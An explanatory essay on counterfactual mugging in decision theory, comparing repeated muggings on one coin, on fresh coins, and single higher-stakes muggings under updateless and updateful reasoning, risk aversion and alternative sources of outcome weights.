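# Repeated counterfactual mugging and single muggings with higher stakes

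## What is counterfactual mugging, and what is being asked about repeating it?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure of the results. Vladimir Nesov posed it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) on the discussion forum LessWrong, where writers have argued over it ever since.

In counterfactual mugging, a character called Omega is perfectly honest and can reliably predict what a person would do, even in a situation that never occurs. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the person for $100. On heads, it pays the person $10,000 if it predicts that the person would have handed over the $100 on tails. The person learns of this only when Omega explains the arrangement and says that the coin has landed tails. Should the person pay? It is a "mugging" because the person who pays gets nothing back, and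 "counterfactual" because the only reward for paying would have come if the coin had landed heads.

### Why refusing looks right, and why paying does

An agent that reasons from its current situation will refuse, because the coin has already landed tails. Paying would make it $100 poorer, and the $10,000 was only on offer for heads. Nesov rules out the usual reasons to pay anyway. The deal is unique and Omega will never come back, so the agent has no reputation to protect. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world, so readers who accept it might hope that a copy of themselves is collecting the prize elsewhere. Nesov addresses this in a postscript by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and gives tails in the overwhelming majority of worlds.

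Now put the same agent back before the toss and let it compare the two ways it might behave. If it is someone who refuses, no money changes hands on either outcome and its expected gain is $0. If it is someone who pays, it stands to win $10,000 on heads and lose $100 on tails:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

So paying looks like a very good deal before the toss and a pure loss after it, even though Omega's terms haven't changed.

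A branch is one way the coin could have come out, so Nesov's problem has a heads branch and a tails branch. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it might face. Here the agent only has to decide when Omega asks for money, so there are two policies, "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". The prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it observes anything, in this case one half for each branch.

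An updateful agent chooses by the probabilities it holds after taking in what it has observed. Once it hears "tails", heads has probability 0 and tails has probability 1, so the sum above becomes 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100, a loss of $100. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best by the prior and follows it whatever it observes, so it keeps the one-half weights and pays. Updateless decision theory, or UDT, is the family of theories in which agents choose this way. An updateless agent still believes the coin landed tails, and it can act differently in different circumstances, but it doesn't use the observation to reweigh the policies.

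So the answer depends on the prior, as a reader of Nesov's post pointed out by inventing a rival to Omega. "No-mega" gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. (The reader's own example used a larger loss on tails and put the limit at 9/29, or about 31%.) Others in the discussion replied that Omega is a given of the problem and No-mega is not. That is a fair defence of the original puzzle, but the $4,950 is still the value of paying under one particular prior, and under a different prior refusing can be worth more.

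Both sides agree that before the toss, an agent would want to bind itself to pay, because even an updateful agent then gives each branch a probability of one half. Nesov describes how it could do so by signing a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. After tails, paying would cost $100 and refusing would cost $1,000, so anyone would pay. The two sides disagree about what the agent should do if it had no chance to commit beforehand, as in Nesov's problem, where Omega reveals the game only after the toss.

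One commenter argued for paying by imagining that the coin had landed in the player's favour. Omega apologises and explains that it would have handed over $10,000, but it simulated a request for $100 and the simulated person refused. The commenter thought anyone in that position would wish to have been the sort of person who pays. Another commenter was unconvinced, because the coin had in fact landed against the player and, without repetition, paying now could not raise the chance of a later prize.

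Repetition entered the argument almost at once, and early commenters mostly used it to make paying seem less strange. One reader said that the decision to pay is far less unintuitive in an iterated game. Another offered a parallel. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left, one of them the winner. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own, picks the loser, and asks for his money back. Some readers thought that you owe it to him. Others agreed that paying Bob makes sense but denied that the case matches Omega's, because you will go on living next to Bob, so the $100 is an investment in the relationship and encourages him to do you a similar favour another day. An updateful agent can accept that reasoning without changing its principles, since the benefit lies in its own future. Repetition that adds this kind of motive changes the problem, and the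 version that prompted the present question leaves that motive out.

### A mugger who comes back every week

Abram Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagined an agent that has paid Omega $100 once. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 and explains that it is still relying on last week's coin flip. In the third week, the agent asks how long this will go on, and Omega answers, "forever". If the coin had landed heads, Omega would also have come every week, and would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which a simulation of the agent in the tails case paid the $100.

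Unlike Bob, this Omega never gives the agent any money, because every visit depends on the same coin toss, which came up tails. Demski asks the reader to suppose that the agent can afford $100 a week, and that losing it hurts less than gaining $10,000 a week would have helped. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also assumes, in a footnote, that money has linear value (each dollar is worth as much as the last) and that later payments count for less than earlier ones, which keeps the value of an endless series finite. By the hundredth week the agent has paid a total of $10,000. Demski suspects that many readers who paid cheerfully at first would by then feel foolish for giving up so much for the sake of a heads outcome that never happened.

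UDT keeps paying. Demski argues that choosing between "pay forever" and "refuse forever" has the same structure as choosing whether to pay once, and that if the first deal was good according to the prior, so is the hundredth. Demski takes the reader's discomfort as a sign that something may be missing from UDT. Not everyone feels that discomfort, and Demski later granted in the comments that the weekly story conveys the intuition only to people who already have it.

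*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* later discusses a suggestion, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, that the weight of each branch might be set by a bargain between the branches. The two outcomes of a fair coin need not then get equal weights. Demski adds that a probability set this way might well be "sensitive to size". Branches that would trade $100 for $10,000 once might not be willing to make the same trade any number of times.

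A commenter on that passage asked whether, if the size of the trade is what matters, there is any reason to study repeated muggings rather than a single mugging with higher stakes. The commenter suggested that repetition might have something to do with learning, but doubted it, because the agent in counterfactual mugging learns nothing relevant as time passes. This seems right about the weekly story as Demski tells it. Omega reports the result of the toss on its first visit, and by the hundredth visit the agent has learned nothing more about that coin. The commenter also wondered whether replacing the coin with a digit of pi might make a difference, since an agent could calculate the digit later, but noted that Omega has already told the agent what the digit is.

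Other readers had similar doubts. One thought the weekly story was much like a mugging in which Omega shows up once and asks for a recurring payment. Another was content to pay every week for the next fifty years, since the total loss and the total win on the two branches would stay in the same proportion ($260,000 against $26 million). This reader did doubt whether to believe in such a bet at all, and whether to trust someone who fails to mention the later payments at the start.

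In reply, Demski conceded that the post connects a lot of threads in a messy way and could have been better organised, and that the bargaining idea has nothing to do with iteration. Demski still gave two reasons for considering repetition. First, the most convincing evidence that an agent faces Omega's problem would be a long record of similar offers in which Omega told the truth and predicted correctly, and an agent that reasons from such a record treats its present decision as one of a sequence. Demski hoped for a principle of learning with guarantees of that sort, stated in terms of long-run frequencies. Second, Demski had an intuition that repeated muggings on the same coin are less tempting than repeated muggings on different coins, and cited a small calculation in the post as support.

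That second reason changes the comparison. The commenter had compared repetition with higher stakes, while Demski's intuition compares two kinds of repetition. The calculation supports only part of that intuition, because it covers five requests on a single coin but not five separate coins. The intuition may still be right, but testing it requires treating the two kinds of repetition separately.

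### Three versions of the problem

Suppose a total of $500 is at risk on the bad side and $50,000 is available on the good side, five times the amounts in Nesov's original problem. Omega can present these stakes as one larger request, five requests on a single coin, or five requests on separate coins. The amounts in the single-coin version match the small calculation in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, where the agent starts with $500. The figures for the other two versions are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from Nesov or Demski.

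| | One larger mugging | One-coin repetition | Fresh-coin repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Omega asks for | $500, once, on tails | $100 on each of five visits, on tails | $100 after each flip that lands tails |
| Number of flips | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Number of branches | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Result for an agent that always pays | +$50,000 or −$500 | +$50,000 or −$500, in five instalments | from −$500 to +$50,000; two heads and three tails give +$19,700 |

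In one-coin repetition, a single flip decides all five muggings, as in Demski's weekly story. In fresh-coin repetition, each mugging has its own independent flip, so a branch is a sequence of five results. There are 2⁵ = 32 such sequences, and in all but two the agent gets both heads and tails.

Four features of these problems can vary separately. The first is the total stake, and raising it can also give the agent reason to doubt that the offer is real. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, commenters raised Omega's demand from $100 to fifteen murders and then to the destruction of the visible universe. One of them objected that an agent facing such a demand should think it more likely that it has gone insane than that Omega is really making the offer. The proposed remedy was to imagine a world where Omega is familiar and has long kept promises of this type. A fair comparison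 between a small mugging and a large one must therefore hold the agent's trust in Omega fixed.

The first two columns of the table have the same total but different numbers of requests. An agent asked once for $500 can only pay or refuse, but an agent asked five times for $100 can also pay some requests and refuse the rest. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* notes that repetition adds such policies, though for UDT they are only intermediate between always paying and never paying.

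Whether the coins are independent is what separates one-coin from fresh-coin repetition, with the stake and the number of visits equal.

The last thing that can vary is the time since Omega revealed the coin. It can grow even without repetition, since Omega might announce tails today and ask for a single $100 two years from now. If Omega flips a new coin for each visit, the time can stay short even over a hundred visits, because each request can come right after its flip.

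In Demski's story, three of these features increase together. By the hundredth week the agent has more at stake, has met more requests, and has known about the coin for ninety-nine weeks. The unease the story produces could come from any of them. If an agent refuses only because of the accumulated total, it should be just as unwilling to pay the whole sum in one request on the first day. If it refuses because it learned about the coin long ago, it should also refuse a single $100 request that arrives two years late.

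## Does repetition differ from a larger stake for an agent that maximises expected utility?

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* treats utility as linear in money, so the agent can calculate in dollars. The calculations below use Nesov's amounts for illustration, but neither Nesov nor Demski gives these calculations.

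### Many requests on one coin

Suppose Omega makes *k* requests that all depend on a single coin, and the agent's policy is to pay *m* of them. On tails the agent loses $100*m*. On heads Omega pays $10,000 for each request that it predicts the agent would have paid, or $10,000*m* in total. Before the toss, the policy is worth

0.5 × $10,000*m* − 0.5 × $100*m* = $4,950*m*

The expected value of a policy depends only on how many requests the agent pays. Each one adds $4,950, whatever the agent does about the others, so the best policy is to pay all *k*, which is worth $4,950*k*. If Omega's reward were only $50, each payment would lower the total by $25, and the best policy would be never to pay. As long as the terms are the same at every visit, either always paying or never paying will do at least as well as paying only some requests.

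In a single mugging with sums *k* times as large, an agent that pays gets either $10,000*k* or −$100*k*, each with probability one half. An agent that always pays when the mugging is repeated *k* times faces the same two results with the same probabilities. Paying only some of the requests has a lower expected value. For example, paying three requests out of five has an expected value of $14,850, compared with $24,750 for paying all five.

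This is why an updateless agent treats the hundredth request like the first. The values add, so earlier payments don't change what the hundredth is worth. An updateful agent also treats repetition and a larger stake as equivalent, but it refuses to pay in both versions. Once it knows that the coin landed tails, each payment is a loss of $100, and *k* payments cost it as much as one payment of $100*k*. If every dollar counts equally, then, neither way of choosing would lead someone to pay once but not a hundred times on the same coin.

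These sums assume that Omega rewards each payment separately, as it does in Demski's story. Suppose instead that Omega offered $50,000 on heads only to an agent that would have paid all five requests on tails. An agent that paid four times and then stopped would lose $400 on tails and win nothing on heads. The choice between always paying and never paying would still match a single mugging for $500, but an agent unsure that it would keep paying would have a reason to refuse from the start. Under Demski's terms it has no such reason, because each payment adds $4,950 in expectation even if the agent later stops.

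### A series with no last week

Demski's Omega never stops coming, so the value of always paying depends on how steeply the agent discounts later weeks. Take a discount factor of 0.999 per week, so that a dollar next week counts for 99.9 cents today, which is a discount of about 5% a year. A dollar every week, starting today, is then worth

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 dollars

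Paying $100 every week forever is therefore equivalent to paying $100,000 once today, and receiving $10,000 every week is equivalent to receiving $10 million today. The policy of always paying is worth $4.95 million, a thousand times the value of Nesov's original mugging. A discount factor of 0.99 would make the multiple a hundred. Either way, the loss and the reward are multiplied by the same number, because on Demski's terms they fall in the same weeks.

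Valued from the first visit, the ninety-nine payments before the hundredth week are worth about $9,430, less than a tenth of the full $100,000. An agent that feels foolish at the hundredth week therefore still has most of the cost ahead of it. Valued from the hundredth visit, the rest of the series is again worth $100,000 against $10 million, so the deal, judged by the prior, is no worse than it was at the start, and the same holds at every visit.

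The arithmetic also works if Omega might stop visiting. The forum post *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* proposes that an agent can turn any finite sequence of decisions into a single decision by treating each complete sequence of choices as one option. A commenter accepted this for a known number of rounds but was less sure about a series with an unknown end. Here the agent can still calculate the expected value when the end is unknown. Suppose that after every visit there is a 0.1% chance, whichever way the coin landed, that Omega will never return. The agent should then expect 1,000 visits and, without discounting, always paying is again worth $4.95 million.

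These sums support the commenter who likened the weekly story to a single visit with a recurring payment, at least for an agent that maximises expected utility. An agent visited once could set up an irrevocable standing order, whereas Demski's agent has to decide again every week. But an updateless agent would sign the order and would not later wish to cancel it, and an updateful agent that had already heard "tails" would never sign. A person may well let the standing order run and still balk at handing over cash every Monday, but the expected utilities give no reason for this difference.

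Demski did not dispute the comparison, and replied that another example in the post, "Lizard World", would probably make a similar point more persuasively and perhaps deserved a more prominent place. In that example, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will end up in a world of lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward an agent whose policy is updateful. If their reward is large enough, a UDT agent will refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth, even when it can see that it is on Earth.

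With Nesov's amounts, *k* muggings on Earth are worth $4,950*k*, so the lizards need to offer more than that. For a single mugging, $4,951 is enough. Lizard World therefore works without repetition, and more muggings only raise the bribe required. Like No-mega, it is a problem about what the prior contains. It may be the better argument for Demski's wider claim that UDT can fail to learn, but it doesn't show a difference between a repeated mugging and a single large one.

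### Fresh coins change the spread

An agent that always pays can expect $4,950 per mugging whether Omega uses one coin for all the muggings or flips a new coin for each, because expected values add whether or not the outcomes are independent. But with two muggings, flipping a new coin for each reduces the chance of a net loss from 1/2 to 1/4. If one coin decides both, the agent ends up with +$20,000 or −$200, each with probability 1/2. If Omega flips a new coin for each, the agent gets +$20,000 with probability 1/4 (two heads), +$9,900 with probability 1/2 (one head and one tail), and −$200 with probability 1/4 (two tails).

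For a longer series, a single head goes a long way. It brings in $10,000, enough to cover ninety-nine tails with $100 to spare. In any series of up to 100 fresh coins, then, an agent that always pays loses money only if every coin lands tails. (At 101 coins, one head and a hundred tails cancel out exactly.)

| Number of muggings | Expected gain, both kinds | Worst result, both kinds | Chance of a net loss, one coin | Chance of a net loss, fresh coins |
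|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,950 | −$100 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | $9,900 | −$200 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | $24,750 | −$500 | 50% | about 3% |
| 10 | $49,500 | −$1,000 | 50% | about 0.1% |
| 100 | $495,000 | −$10,000 | 50% | about 1 in 10³⁰ |

The standard deviation measures how far results spread around their average. It grows in proportion to the number of muggings when one coin decides them all, but only with the square root of that number when each mugging has a fresh coin. For a hundred muggings, it is $505,000 with one coin and $50,500 with fresh coins.

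An agent that values every dollar equally assigns the same value, $495,000, to a hundred muggings on one coin, a hundred on fresh coins and a single mugging for $10,000. Most people would not be indifferent between them, and I suspect that the differences in the last column of the table largely explain why repetition seems to make paying sensible.

### What a future flip offers an updateful agent

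Fresh coins also change what an updateful agent has reason to do. Suppose the agent has just heard "tails" for the first time, and all of Omega's later visits depend on the same coin. It already gives heads a probability of zero on every visit, so signing Nesov's contract, which makes refusal more expensive than payment, would cost it $100 a visit and bring in nothing.

If each future visit depends on a new coin, the agent gives heads a probability of one half. Committing now to pay on tails then has an expected value of $4,950 per flip, or $490,050 over ninety-nine future flips, so the agent should sign a contract that covers all of them. It should exclude today's request from the contract because today's coin has already landed tails.

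Fresh-coin repetition therefore gives an updateful agent a reason to commit itself to future payments. Whether it should also pay today depends on whether paying today affects what Omega will predict later. If Omega can read the contract, or the agent's whole way of deciding, paying $100 today gains the agent nothing. But if the agent can't sign contracts and has to rely on habit, refusing today might make it more likely to refuse next time. Paying today is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being a payer in just one later mugging by a little over two percentage points, because 2% of the $4,950 expected gain is $99.

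This helps in judging the early claims that repetition makes paying reasonable. The LessWrong wiki's article on *Counterfactual Mugging* reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, that someone who faces the problem repeatedly should pay to improve the chance of gaining $10,000 in the next round. The article adds that paying then also seems right under causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, although the theory implies refusing in the single case. The argument works if each round has a new coin flip and paying today does improve that chance. It fails if one flip decides every round, because no later round then offers any chance of $10,000. The reader who found it less unintuitive to pay in an iterated game was presumably thinking of new flips. The reader who refused to pay because there was no repetition would have no better reason to pay Demski's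 weekly Omega.

An older puzzle already includes the equivalent of a fresh coin toss for each encounter. Josh von Korff, then a physics student, described the case, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported it in 2007. A commenter under Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed to that report. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. The god gives the traveller a gold coin only if the traveller would have given a beggar a penny. Von Korff remarked that if this were people's only way to get food, they would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread. That depends on the encounters being drawn afresh for each traveller each day. If a single toss decided that everyone would always meet beggars, people would see the generous growing poorer, and meanness would spread.

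In a later exchange under Nesov's post, one commenter preferred the beggars-and-gods version because a traveller who meets a beggar can still think that being generous will be worthwhile overall. Another commenter objected that the series must end. If the last coin lands tails, the agent has no future reward to earn by paying, so it refuses, and Omega foresees this. Paying in the previous round therefore can't earn a reward in the last one, so the agent refuses then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The first commenter answered that people can't predict the odds of another round accurately enough for this to happen.

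The objection succeeds against an agent that pays only to earn the next reward and knows which round is the last. It fails if the agent has signed a contract, because the agent signs before the final flip, while heads still has a probability of one half. Uncertainty about which round is the last can also help against the objection. But in all these cases the agent's reason to pay comes from flips that have not happened yet, and Nesov's original question was about an agent with no future flips. Demski also treats the two kinds of repetition differently, hoping in a footnote for agents that learn to pay on independent coins, while the condition of Eventual Learning would have them stop paying on a single old coin.

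### If extra dollars matter less to the rich

Most people would get less out of an extra $10,000 if they were already rich. Economists represent this with a concave utility function, one whose graph flattens as wealth rises. An agent with such a function is averse to risk. Does risk aversion make repeated muggings different from a single large one?

A concave utility function can make repeated muggings on fresh coins better than repeated muggings on one coin. Let *X* be the result of one mugging for an agent that pays, either +$10,000 or −$100. After *n* muggings, the agent has gained *nX* if they all used one coin, or *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *Xₙ* if each used a fresh coin. The fresh-coin total equals the average of *nX*₁, *nX*₂, …, *nXₙ*, and with a concave function the utility of an average is at least as high as the average of the utilities. Each *nXᵢ* has the same probability distribution as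 the one-coin total *nX*. So before any coin has landed, always paying on fresh coins is at least as good as always paying on one coin, for every concave utility function and any number of muggings.

This confirms Demski's intuition that repeated muggings on the same coin are less tempting than ones on different coins. But the reason is risk aversion, so the same ranking would hold for ordinary bets with no predictor.

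An example with logarithmic utility, for which each doubling of wealth is equally welcome, shows how the three versions compare. Such an agent should accept a single mugging for an amount *s* out of a wealth of *w* if

(*w* + 100*s*) × (*w* − *s*) > *w*²

which is true whenever *s* is less than 99% of *w*. At Nesov's stake of $100, only an agent with about $101 or less would refuse, so risk aversion of this sort can hardly explain why people are reluctant to pay once. To make it matter, suppose that the agent has $10,000 and that Omega puts $9,920 at risk against a reward of $992,000.

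| Version | Best policy before any flip | Sure wealth the agent would value equally |
|---|---|---|
| One request for $9,920 | refuse | $10,000 |
| Two requests for $4,960 on one coin | pay one, refuse the other | about $50,500 |
| Two requests for $4,960 on fresh coins | pay both | about $67,000 |

Paying the single large request would leave the agent as well off as a sure $8,953, so it refuses. If two requests depend on one coin, paying both would be exactly as bad, but the agent can now pay only half. Repetition helps here only because it divides the demand, so a single request would help just as much if Omega let the agent choose how much to pay. In Demski's bargaining calculation the agent also stops partway, but for a different reason. If each request has its own coin, the agent pays both, because the chance of ending up with only $80 falls from a half to a quarter.

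These versions all have the same total at stake. Comparing one small mugging with many of the same size raises an old argument in economics. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would gain $200 if they won and lose $100 if they lost. One colleague declined because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He would come out ahead if he won at least 34 of the 100 tosses, and the chance of that is over 99%.

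Samuelson thought this was a fallacy. A hundred bets could lose $10,000, and an agent that maximises expected utility must include the full disutility of that loss in its calculation, however unlikely the loss is. He proved that an agent that would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth within some range should also refuse any sequence of independent bets of that kind that keeps its wealth within the range. The proof works backwards from the last bet. Whatever happens in the first ninety-nine bets, the agent would be better off without the hundredth. Once the hundredth is dropped, the same reasoning applies to the ninety-ninth, and so on until none remain.

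Before any coin has landed, a series of muggings that each use a fresh coin is such a sequence. If an agent would refuse to commit to paying in one of them at every wealth level it might reach, it should also refuse to commit to paying in a hundred. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which would split the risk instead of adding to it. Replacing one request for $500 with five requests for $100, each on a fresh coin, splits the risk in the same way.

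A simpler result holds for muggings on one coin, and it doesn't depend on what the agent would do at other levels of wealth. If utility is concave, each further payment on the same coin adds less expected utility than the one before. So if the first payment is already a bad deal for the agent, a hundred payments are worse.

The condition about other levels of wealth matters when each bet uses a fresh coin. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence might be acceptable if the single bet became acceptable at higher incomes. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, describes counterexamples by other economists in which the utility function has a kink at a particular level of wealth, so a person with that wealth refuses one bet but accepts two.

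A mugging can have the same feature. Imagine an agent for which each dollar below its present wealth counts 150 times as much as each dollar above it. By its prior, paying in one mugging is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 × 150, or −2,500, so it refuses. Paying twice on the same coin is worth −5,000. Paying twice on fresh coins is worth

0.25 × 20,000 + 0.5 × 9,900 − 0.25 × 200 × 150 = 2,450

and so it pays. A weight of 150 is absurd as a description of a person, and the example needs it only because Omega's terms are so generous. For the lunchtime bet a weight of 2.5 is enough, giving −25 for one bet and +25 for two.

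Economists disagree about how much such cases matter. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) argued that accepting a long series of good bets while refusing each one singly is consistent with expected utility theory, and not even unusual. Whelan summarises the conditions as a limit on the utility lost from losing and no limit on the utility gained from winning. Whelan instead makes the standard assumption, which has some experimental support, that people mind a given bet less as they get richer. Under that assumption, a longer series is generally harder to accept. With one common utility function (minus one divided by wealth), a person needs at least $401 to accept the lunchtime bet once and at least $1,103 to accept it eleven times. Some people would accept a series but prefer a shorter one. In one calculation, a person with $1,719 would accept twelve bets that each win $110 or lose $100, but would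 most like to take six.

Whelan proves the result for small bets and checks larger ones numerically, excluding any that could leave the person with nothing. This is not a general theorem, but it covers the utility functions economists mostly use. For agents with these utility functions, repeating a mugging at the same stake with a new coin each time is unlikely to turn a refusal into an acceptance.

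The colleague explained that he was virtually sure to come out ahead, but this reasoning departs from expected utility. Chew and Epstein (1987), in *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles*, showed that more general theories of preference allow a risk-averse agent to accept many copies of a gamble that it would refuse singly at any level of wealth. Samuelson considered the cruder rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. This rule does distinguish the two kinds of repetition. Paying on one coin leaves the agent better off exactly half the time, however many requests there are, while paying on two fresh coins does so three times out of four.

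But the rule is seriously flawed because it can produce circular preferences. Suppose option A is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, B is no bet at all, and C is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. The rule ranks A above B and B above C, but it also ranks C above A. This is because C does better unless A brings its small gain and C its small loss, which happens a little more than a quarter of the time. The rule also recommends a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would take.

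Concave utility can therefore make an agent pay some requests and refuse others, and it can make fresh coin flips more attractive than a single flip. Neither effect explains the unease about Demski's weekly visits, because Demski stipulates that the agent can afford them and that every dollar counts the same. If the right answer there still depends on how much is at stake, the weights on heads and tails must change with the stake, so the two sides of a fair coin would not always get equal weight.

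## Where could the weight of each outcome come from, if not from the coin?

An agent that pays Omega after hearing "tails" must let the heads payoff count for something, even though it is sure that heads did not happen. A branch's weight is how much its payoff counts in a decision. The weight on heads may once have been a probability, but it no longer matches the agent's beliefs when Omega asks for the money.

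It doesn't have to be large. Write *h* for the weight on heads and 1 − *h* for the weight on tails. With Nesov's amounts, paying is better than refusing if

10,000*h* > 100(1 − *h*)

which is true whenever *h* is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. If the agent pays *k* requests on the same coin, or one request *k* times as large, the policy is worth *k* × (10,100*h* − 100). The size of *k* can't turn a positive number in those brackets into a negative one.

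| Weight on heads | Value of paying once | Value of paying a hundred times on one coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$100 | −$10,000 |
| 0.5% | −$49.50 | −$4,950 |
| 1/101 | $0 | $0 |
| 2% | $102 | $10,200 |
| 50% | $4,950 | $495,000 |

So an agent that values money linearly and uses a fixed weight has no reason to pay once and refuse the hundredth request. If the weight is exactly 1/101, it may pay three requests out of five, but only because every number of payments is worth the same. It would have a reason to stop partway only if the weight changed with the stake, and whether the weight can change depends on where it comes from.

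### The chance before the toss

The obvious source is the chance of heads before the toss, which for a fair coin is one half, about fifty times the threshold. But Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. As a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out, anyone who applies UDT to the story has to construct a prior in which heads still had an even chance. Accuracy alone would not lead to that prior, since the most accurate belief about a coin that landed tails gives heads no chance. Demski concludes that choosing a prior for UDT requires some standard beyond accuracy.

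The forum post *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* gives an example where the answer depends on the choice of prior. Omega uses the first digit of 2 to the power of 65,536. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays $9, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The agent already knows that the digit is 2.

The agent must first work out whether Omega would be playing this game if the digit were odd. If not, there is nothing to gain by paying. If so, paying loses $10 in the even world and gains $9 in the odd one, but the agent still doesn't know how much the odd world should count. It can't get that weight from within either world, because the digit's parity is certain in each. The post's solution is to weight each world by the probability the agent would give it without knowing the digit.

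For that it uses Benford's law, a rule about first digits in many collections of numbers. The digit *d* comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Adding up the frequencies for 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives 39.11% for an even digit, which leaves 60.89% for an odd one. Paying is then worth

0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 ≈ $1.57

and the agent should pay. With equal weights it would lose 50 cents on average and should refuse.

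A commenter restated the ordinary coin version as two programs, one in which the agent decides whether to pay and one in which the predictor decides whether to reward it. The commenter stipulated that the agent cares about both equally, so it maximises the total money. The post's author replied that equal care makes sense if it is part of the problem's description, but that otherwise nobody knows where it comes from. In Nesov's problem, it comes from the description of the coin as "fair".

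Another commenter proposed that the weight should reflect the agent's uncertainty about why Omega picked this number. Omega might instead have used a digit of pi, which seems equally likely to be odd or even. The commenter gave no figures, but the agent needs a weight of at least 10/19 (about 52.6%) on odd to break even. If the tower and the digit of pi are the only two possibilities, the agent should pay if it gives the tower a probability above about 24%.

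This kind of weight depends on how Omega chooses its question. Raising the sums doesn't change the weight unless the sums are evidence about how Omega chooses.

### How much the agent cares about heads

The weight might instead express what the agent values. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai, who helped develop UDT, considers four interpretations of probability. It could be a belief about which possible world is real. If all possible worlds are real, it could be a belief about which one you are in. It could measure how real each world is. Or, if all possible worlds are real, it could measure how much you care about each one. Dai's main worry about all four is that the weights seem arbitrary, since you have no grounds for preferring one set to another before you have observed anything. Dai leans towards the last interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values,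 and because it fits well with UDT.

On that reading, an agent that pays after tails does so because it still cares what happens on heads, not because it is mistaken about the coin. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, a 90% chance of heads means that you care nine times as much about the futures in which the coin lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. In the same terms, Nesov's threshold means that an agent should refuse only if it cares more than a hundred times as much about tails as about heads. The ratio is that large because Omega's reward is so much larger than the payment it asks for. If the reward were $101, the threshold would be 100/201, and an agent that cared even slightly less about heads than about tails could reasonably refuse.

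The obvious objection is that an agent free to choose its weights could choose convenient ones. A commenter under Dai's post asked why anyone should not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, in which everything turns out well. The reply was that people don't care only about the worlds that suit them, just as they don't change their utility functions to make everything infinitely good. This seems fair, since an agent that cared about heads yesterday can't stop caring merely because Omega now asks for payment. But the reply gives no grounds for criticising an agent whose care for heads was always below 1/101.

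Values can affect a probability even when someone tries to define it by bets. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) discusses Sleeping Beauty, whom researchers wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of each waking. If she bets pieces of chocolate on heads, her odds imply a probability between 0.333 and 0.382. The exact figure depends on whether eating two identical chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one. Matolcsi still finds probabilities useful for everyday questions such as whether it will rain, and a coin toss, taken by itself, seems to be one of those.

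### An attitude to risk

The risk aversion in the previous section arose because an extra dollar was worth less to a richer agent. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory in which an agent can be risk-averse even if every dollar is worth the same to it. The agent can value a gamble by starting with its worst result and adding each possible improvement multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that improvement (Buchak 2017, *Precis of Risk and Rationality*). The function *r* never decreases, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with probability 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4.

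Buchak illustrates this with a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 units of utility and a risky start-up with an expected utility of 4.01. An expected utility maximiser narrowly prefers the start-up. An agent that uses *p*² values the start-up at only 3.10 and takes the job, although both agents agree on how likely and how good each outcome is.

Before Omega tosses the coin, the worst result of paying is −$100, and there is an even chance of doing $10,100 better. The policy of paying is therefore worth

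−100 + *r*(1/2) × 10,100

so *r*(1/2) acts as the weight on heads, and the threshold is again 1/101. An agent that uses *p*² values the policy at $2,425 and pays. To refuse, it would need to be far more cautious. With *r*(*p*) = *p*⁷, for example, an even chance counts for 1/128, and paying is worth about −$21. A risk attitude can't replace the prior, though. Because *r*(0) = 0, an agent that has updated on tails gives heads no weight, however bold it is.

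Repeating the mugging *k* times on one coin multiplies every result and the value of paying by *k*. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) shows more generally that changing the scale of utility never changes which of two gambles this theory prefers. The *p*⁷ agent therefore refuses a hundred muggings on one coin just as it refuses one. Easwaran also extends the theory to agents that give infinite weight to the worst outcome. Such an agent would refuse no matter how large the reward.

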